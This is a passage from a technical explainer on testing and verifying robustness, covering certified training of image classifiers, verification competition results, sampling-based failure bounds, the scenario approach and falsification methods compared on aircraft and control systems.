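If a quantity is monotone, as with load and bending, the restriction rules out only wrong answers and may have no drawback. Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce monotonicity. In one part of the 2026 competition, the verifiers were given 50 cases about monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks, and four verifiers found a violation in every case. Ladner and colleagues don't explain how the proposers selected these cases, so the results don't show how common such violations are.

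Image classifiers need a less drastic restriction. In *certified training*, developers lower a calculated bound on the worst loss in the perturbation box, often along with the loss under attack. The network can still take almost any shape, but it learns weights for which the bounds are tight. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained in this way, with up to 1,000 seconds to verify each image:

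| Dataset and epsilon | Network | Accuracy on original images (%) | Proved right throughout the box (%) | Ran out of time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues tested was 92.6 per cent accurate. The networks aren't directly comparable, but the loss of accuracy at 8/255 is clearly large. At the same epsilon, the best network in Pan and Yao's benchmark withstood AutoAttack on 50.5 per cent of images, compared with the 35.5 per cent proved here. Some of that difference comes from requiring a guarantee, and some may be failures that AutoAttack missed.

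At 2/255, the verifier proved fewer cases for the wide network than for the standard one, but it also ran out of time more often on the wide network. If it had proved every unfinished case, the wide network would have had more proofs, at 74.6 per cent against 72.6.

Developers can therefore obtain a proof by accepting some loss of accuracy and some extra computing time. Balunović and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks on rotations of up to 2°. One, trained to have tight bounds, was only 40.2 per cent accurate, but even crude interval bounds proved robustness for 77.8 per cent of the pictures it classified correctly. The other, trained on PGD attacks, was 83.8 per cent accurate. Interval bounds proved robustness for just 1.3 per cent of its correctly classified pictures, while DeepG's linear bounds did so for 91.1 per cent, taking an average of about nine minutes per picture.

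### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the conditions in the stated set, which may be much smaller than its description suggests. One group of competition cases concerns a robot's camera that moves or turns slightly. The winner solved 99 per cent of them, but the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre and the turns around 0.00025°, and the camera will move much further in ordinary use. Combined changes can also fall outside the set. A proof about rotation alone would not have covered the pictures that Engstrom and colleagues' networks got wrong only when the pictures were both rotated and shifted.

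The requirement can be wrong or incomplete. For an object detector in the competition, the requirement is that at least one of its boxes still identifies the right object, so a detector that also reported ten objects that weren't there would satisfy it. In another benchmark, the verifier must prove that a controller keeps a small drone stable, but a neural network trained to imitate the drone's physics replaces the real equations. The proof then applies to the network, and engineers need a separate argument that the real drone behaves closely enough like it.

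Most proofs also assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer can't store 100,000,001 exactly. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two computers that add up the same weights in a different order can therefore produce slightly different scores, and may classify an image differently if it is very close to the boundary between two classes.

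Because of rounding, the competition's judges used to accept a violation even if it broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one program could correctly prove a requirement while another received credit for finding a violation of it. Since 2026, the input has had to lie exactly within its limits. If the output misses a true violation by no more than 0.0001, the program still gets its points, but the judges don't count the result as evidence against a proof.

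Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. PyRAT, which came third, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also require a margin larger than any likely rounding error. With a margin of 0.001, the two-unit network would no longer pass at x = 0.75, where its output is exactly at the limit.

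## What can a finite set of tests show when no proof is available?

Using a verifier requires the network's weights, and applying a theorem about corners requires knowing the shape of g. Engineers often have neither. They may only have a simulator that reports how well the system did under each condition they enter. They can't use it to rule out every failure, but if they choose the conditions at random, they can put an upper bound on how common failures are.

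### What a run of passes is worth

Suppose a share p of the conditions in the uncertainty set fails. A random condition then passes with probability 1 − p, and N independent random conditions all pass with probability

(1 − p)^N

If 1 per cent of conditions fail, the probability that 100 tests all pass is 0.37, but the probability that 1,375 tests all pass is just under one in a million. Both probabilities are smaller if more conditions fail. So an engineer who sees 1,375 passes in a row can conclude that fewer than 1 per cent of conditions fail, which is called a *zero-failure bound*. This rule has at most a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a false conclusion.

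If the engineer accepts an error probability of d, the number of tests needed is ln(1/d) / ln(1/(1 − p)), rounded up. *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-RoMulOC* (2016), which analyses controllers for the DEMETER satellite, calls this kind of formula a "log-over-log" bound.

| Failure share to rule out | Tests for a 5% error probability | Tests for a one-in-a-million error probability |
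|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| one in a million | about 3 million | about 13.8 million |

The number of tests needed doesn't depend on the number of uncertain parameters. A system with three parameters needs 1,375 tests, and so does an image with 3,072 values. Checking every corner would take 8 tests for the system and 2^3072 for the image.

The bound also applies to the worst value seen. If an engineer records the largest g among 1,375 random conditions, then, with the same confidence, fewer than 1 per cent of all conditions give a larger g. The bound doesn't limit how much larger it can be. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008) credits Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, and also Khargonekar and Tikku, with sample-size bounds for this kind of estimate.

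Estimating the share of cases that fail takes far more tests than showing that the share is small. Estimating it to within one percentage point, with the same one-in-a-million error probability, takes about 72,500 tests under the standard Chernoff bound.

The vibrating machine fails over about 16 per cent of its speed range, but tests at the two end speeds don't detect this because both lie outside the failing band. If twenty speeds were chosen at random and tested, the chance that all of them would miss the band is only about 3 per cent.

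### Rare failures and hostile conditions

Suppose the failing region takes up one millionth of the set. The probability that 1,375 random tests all miss it is (1 − 0.000001)^1375, or about 99.9 per cent. A service exposed to ten million random conditions a day would still enter that region about ten times a day.

The share of conditions that fail depends on how the engineer draws them. Suppose a different machine fails only at speeds between r = 0.999 and r = 1.001, a thousandth of its range. If speeds are drawn uniformly at random from the range, 1,375 tests have about a one-in-four chance of all passing, and the conclusion that fewer than 1 per cent of speeds fail would be correct. But if the factory then runs the machine only at r = 1, it will fail the whole time.

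An attacker who searches for a bad input can do more harm than chance variation in a factory. In the earlier example of a picture with 3,072 values, the FGSM corner raised the loss by 9.6, while random signs typically changed it by 0.17. If all the slopes are the same size and a rise of 1 is enough to change the classifier's answer, only about one random corner in 200 million would change it. The classifier would probably pass a million random tests and still fail on the first attack. Engstrom and colleagues also found a large gap in practice between their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy after one random rotation and shift and its worst-case accuracy over the whole grid.

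### Designing against random scenarios

The zero-failure bound assumes that the engineers finished the design before they drew the tests. If they adjust the design until it passes, passing is weaker evidence that it will work in other conditions. The *scenario approach*, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced and Campi and Simone Garatti later sharpened, extends the bound to designs that depend on the tests. Engineers draw N random conditions, called scenarios, and choose the best design, by a chosen measure, that passes all of them.

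Let n be the number of adjustable numbers in the design. If the requirement is convex in those numbers, the probability that the finished design fails on more than a share p of all conditions is at most

the sum, for i from 0 to n − 1, of C(N, i) pⁱ(1 − p)^(N − i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of N. When n = 1, the sum has only one term, (1 − p)^N, which is the zero-failure bound again. For p = 1 per cent and an error probability of one in a million:

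| Adjustable numbers in the design | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,375 |
| 10 | about 3,260 |
| 100 | about 15,500 |

*Scenario optimization with certificates and applications to anti-windup design* (2014) gives a simpler bound that grows in proportion to n and to 1/p, but only logarithmically as the error probability shrinks.

Suppose a designer must choose x, the amplification the vibrating machine's mount will tolerate, and a stronger mount costs more. Designing for the two end speeds gives x = 1, and that mount would fail at about 70 per cent of the speeds in between. Designing for 1,375 random speeds sets x to the largest amplification among them, which will almost certainly be very close to the true peak of 10.

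The requirement here is A(r) − x ≤ 0. Its left side is linear, and therefore convex, in the design variable x, but it has a sharp hump in r. The scenario approach allows this hump. *A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems* (2024) states the condition as convexity in the design variables for each value of the uncertain ones. The function only has to be measurable in the uncertain variables, a technical condition that practically any engineering formula meets. A corner check, by contrast, depends on the function's shape in those variables.

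Convexity in the design variables matters because it limits how many scenarios can influence the result. A ball rolling down a tilted table inside a fence that encloses a convex area comes to rest against one stretch of fence or in the angle between two. Similarly, the optimal design with n adjustable numbers is determined by at most n scenarios. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) notes that this limit holds however many scenarios there are. Removing any of the others would leave the design unchanged, so they act almost like new tests that the design has passed.

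Without convexity, a design could depend on every tested scenario. In the extreme, it could be a lookup table that stores the right response to each tested scenario and does nothing otherwise, so it would pass every test but fail in almost all other conditions.

Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Even for a convex problem with a million adjustable numbers, the bound would require more than 100 million scenarios to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent. The theorem's other assumptions are milder. Those listed in *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) are that the scenarios are independent, that the problem has a solution, and that certain degenerate cases are excluded.

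A scenario design is usually less conservative than one that must survive the worst case, because it can ignore some rare conditions. A cutting-set method gives a stronger guarantee, but only if its search is exact. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) applies the scenario approach to controllers that must plan ahead under uncertainty.

### One budget, several ways to spend it

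Suppose an engineer can run only 1,024 tests of a system with ten uncertain parameters. Testing every corner of the box would use all of them, and a grid with three values per parameter would need 59,049. The table gives the chance of finding each of three kinds of failing region with all the corners, with 1,024 random points, and with 512 of each, where the 512 corners are chosen at random.

| Failing region | Share of the box | Corners | Random points | Half and half |
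|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around one corner, out to a tenth of every range | 1 in 10 billion | certain | 1 in 10 million | 50% |
| The middle 60% of every range at once | 0.6% | none | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| The middle fifth of one range, whatever the other values | 20% | none | almost certain | almost certain |

Half and half is never the best choice in this table, but it is the only one with a good chance in every row. An optimiser can do better than any of these choices if earlier test results show which way g rises, but it can do worse if those results are misleading.

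### Comparisons on aircraft

Corner checks and optimisers can agree closely when there are few parameters. In *Optimisation-Based Clearance*, Varga analysed a fighter model at eight combinations of speed and altitude and a range of angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). With the five or six most important uncertain parameters, the corner check and the optimiser rejected almost the same conditions on a test of stability margins. The corner check was faster with five parameters, but the best optimisers were faster with six.

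Varga could not practically run a corner check on the full parameter sets, because it would have taken about 16 times as long for one set and 500 times for another. The optimiser could handle the full sets, and it rejected many conditions that both methods had accepted with fewer parameters. The worst had a stability margin of 0.0006, where anything below about 1 is a failure. Most of this gain came from varying more parameters at once, so it does not show that the new failures lay between corners. On another requirement, whose calculated values were noisy, a gradient-based search did somewhat worse than the corner check.

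In *Flight Control System Validation Using Global Nonlinear Optimisation Algorithms*, Forssell and Hydén looked for the largest angle of attack that another fighter model reached during a violent manoeuvre. The traditional method tested a grid of speeds and altitudes, with five uncertain aircraft properties set to their limits at each point. The optimisers could choose any value for each of the seven quantities.

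| Search | Simulations | Largest angle found | Speed (Mach) | Altitude (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with corners | 2,160 | 30.13° | 0.40 | 3,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 737 | 33.31° | 0.44 | 2,231 |
| Simulated annealing | 392 | 33.15° | 0.45 | 2,170 |

Both optimisers put the five uncertain properties at or very near their limits, so testing those properties at the corners was reasonable. The grid missed the peak because the peak lay between Mach 0.4 and 0.5 and between 2,000 and 3,000 metres. Forssell and Hydén don't give the permitted angle, so underestimating the worst case may not have meant clearing an unsafe design.

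Weiser (2025), in *Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System*, began with grid tests of a solar-powered aircraft. Weiser then used an optimiser to vary the flight condition, the gust, the aircraft's balance and six aerodynamic properties, and found gusts that would make the aircraft stall or exceed its speed limit. The aircraft did neither in 3,000 random simulations that kept the aerodynamics and balance at their expected values.

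That comparison favours the optimiser, because the random tests could not vary the aerodynamics or the balance. But in the stall case, the gust length was 58 metres, within a range of 5 to 100, and no aerodynamic error exceeded about 70 per cent of its limit. A corner check would not have included this combination, although it might have found a stall elsewhere. Weiser chose 3,000 runs to show a failure probability below 0.1 per cent. If all 3,000 pass, the zero-failure bound supports that claim with an error probability of 5 per cent.

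In *Robustness analysis of a reusable launch vehicle flight control law*, Menon, Postlethwaite and colleagues also compared an optimiser with random simulation and concluded that the optimiser could make the analysis more reliable and more efficient.

### Comparisons on other control systems

Ramezani, Claessen and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Cyber-Physical Systems Using a Line-Search Falsification Method*, compared six methods on standard problems, including a car's automatic gearbox, a wind turbine and an F-16's ground-collision system. For most requirements, each method had 20 attempts, with up to 1,000 simulations per attempt.

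Random points found failures in more cases than corners did, but corners needed far fewer simulations when they worked. Alternating between the two found more failures than either alone. On the problems that corners or random points could solve, alternating also beat all three optimisers.

The optimisers helped on the harder problems. Ramezani and colleagues' optimiser, which searches along random lines, found violations of three gearbox requirements in every attempt, while corners, random points and Nelder–Mead search never found any. It also found violations of a requirement on a line of cars in 10 per cent of attempts, and no other method found any. Nelder–Mead did best on two other gearbox requirements. The line search found the most failures overall, though its designers ran the comparison.

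All six methods missed a failure in a steam condenser whose single input ranges from 3.99 to 4.01. Other researchers had already found it with a search that, unlike these six, used knowledge of the system's inner workings. Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Input Pulse Generators*, noticed that the input from that search switched between its two extremes in a nearly regular rhythm, so they described the input as a regular pulse and varied only its period. The mixture of corners and random points then found the failure in every attempt, after 221 simulations on average. Ramezani and colleagues attribute the failure to resonance. As with the vibrating machine, the dangerous frequency was in the middle of a range, and a simple search could find it once it varied the frequency directly.

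Theory gives some support for testing inputs that jump between extremes. *Flight control law clearance using worst case inputs* reports that for a linear aircraft model, the worst input uses only maximum and minimum values if the aircraft's state is unrestricted. Once the state has to stay within limits, the permitted inputs no longer form a box, and the worst input may also use intermediate values.

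No single search method seems best for systems that contain neural networks either. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) tested four methods on AI-controlled systems, and each missed a failure in at least one system that another method caught. Sorokin (2024) measured how much of the failing region each method covered in an automated valet parking system and a handwritten-digit classifier. Two popular optimisers covered it no better than random points did. An optimiser that searches for the most severe failures may leave other failing areas unexplored, which matters to engineers who want to know everything they have to fix.

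Combinatorial testing gives each parameter a few values and builds a short list of tests in which every combination of values for any two parameters, or any three, appears at least once. For ten parameters with two values each, six tests cover every pair. *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* applied the method to automated driving functions. Combinatorial testing found every kind of failure in the study, while guided search and random testing did not do so in all experiments. However, it tests only the chosen values, so it would miss a failure that occurs only between them.

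### Testing the corner assumption itself

After testing the corners, an engineer can run a few more tests to check whether the corner results can be trusted. With one uncertain parameter, the simplest check is to test the midpoint. If g is higher there than at both ends, it is not quasiconvex, and the usual reason for trusting the ends no longer applies.

| System | One end | Other end | Midpoint | Is the midpoint worst? |
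|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrating machine, r from 0 to 2 (amplification) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 10.0 | yes |
| First heat exchanger network (shortfall in the 10 K gap, in K) | 0 | −0.2 | 16.3 | yes |
| Chip signal at 0.4 V (relative delay) | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.999 | yes |
| Vibrating machine, r from 0 to 4 (amplification) | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.33 | no |

The check can be informative even when the midpoint passes. If the permitted delay were 1.02, for example, the chip signal would pass all three tests, but the engineer would still know to look for a peak between the limits.

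In the last row, the midpoint is at r = 2, well past the resonance at r = 1. The three values are consistent with a convex function, so the check does not detect that the machine shakes itself apart at resonance.

When several parameters vary within a box, the engineer should change one at a time. Changing them together can mislead, because a multi-affine function such as xy can be higher at the centre of a square than at two opposite corners, even though the corner check is valid for it. The engineer fixes all but one parameter at random values, then tests the remaining one at its lowest, middle and highest values. If the middle value gives the worst result, the premise of the corner check is false. The fixed values must lie inside their ranges, because a system can behave perfectly along every edge of the box and still fail near the centre.

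If testing only the corners is justified by assuming that g is multi-affine, a much stricter check is possible. The corner values then determine g exactly everywhere in the box, and its value at the centre must be their average. If g is clearly higher or lower than predicted at any point, the assumption is false.

A sweep tests many points along a line instead of a single point. Kim and colleagues' distortion measure tests 100 points between an image and its FGSM corner. Ramezani and colleagues' line search tests both ends of a line and a point between them, then repeatedly halves part of the line, guided by the results. It moves to a new line after three steps without improvement. Of the four ways they tried to draw the lines, the best ran each line from one limit of the box to another. A sweep can still miss a peak narrower than the gap between test points, unless the engineer has a bound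 on the slope of g.

Testing a classifier at several perturbation sizes can expose a weak attack. The box of allowed perturbations for a small epsilon lies inside the box for a larger one, so true robust accuracy can't rise as epsilon grows. Suppose a network scores 40 per cent under attack at 2/255 and 70 per cent at 8/255. The smaller attack found errors on 60 per cent of the images, and those errors also lie in the larger boxes, but the larger attack found errors on only 30 per cent. It therefore missed errors on at least 30 per cent of the images. Scores that fall as epsilon grows are consistent with a good attack but don't establish that the attack is good, since a weak one can also produce them.

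A finite set of tests can disprove the corner assumption with a single violation but cannot prove it. If 299 randomly chosen lines all pass the three-point check, the zero-failure bound gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of such lines would fail it. A dangerous peak could still lie on an untested line, or between the three points checked on a line that passed.

### Keeping some tests back

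Engineers can apply the zero-failure bound to any design, including a neural network, if they test it on random points not used to design or train it. The bound holds regardless of the shape of g or the number of weights. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) combines the two approaches, using extra tests on a finished scenario design to assess how often it will fail.

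If a design fails at a held-out point and the engineers adjust it in response, they need to draw a new set of points.

Testing one design after another until one passes also weakens the conclusion, even with new points each time. If the engineers try 100 designs, test each on 1,375 new points and keep the first that passes, the chance of accepting one with a failure share of 1 per cent or more is at most 0.01 per cent. With only 299 points per design, each design that bad has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing. If all 100 were that bad, the chance that at least one would pass could be over 99 per cent.
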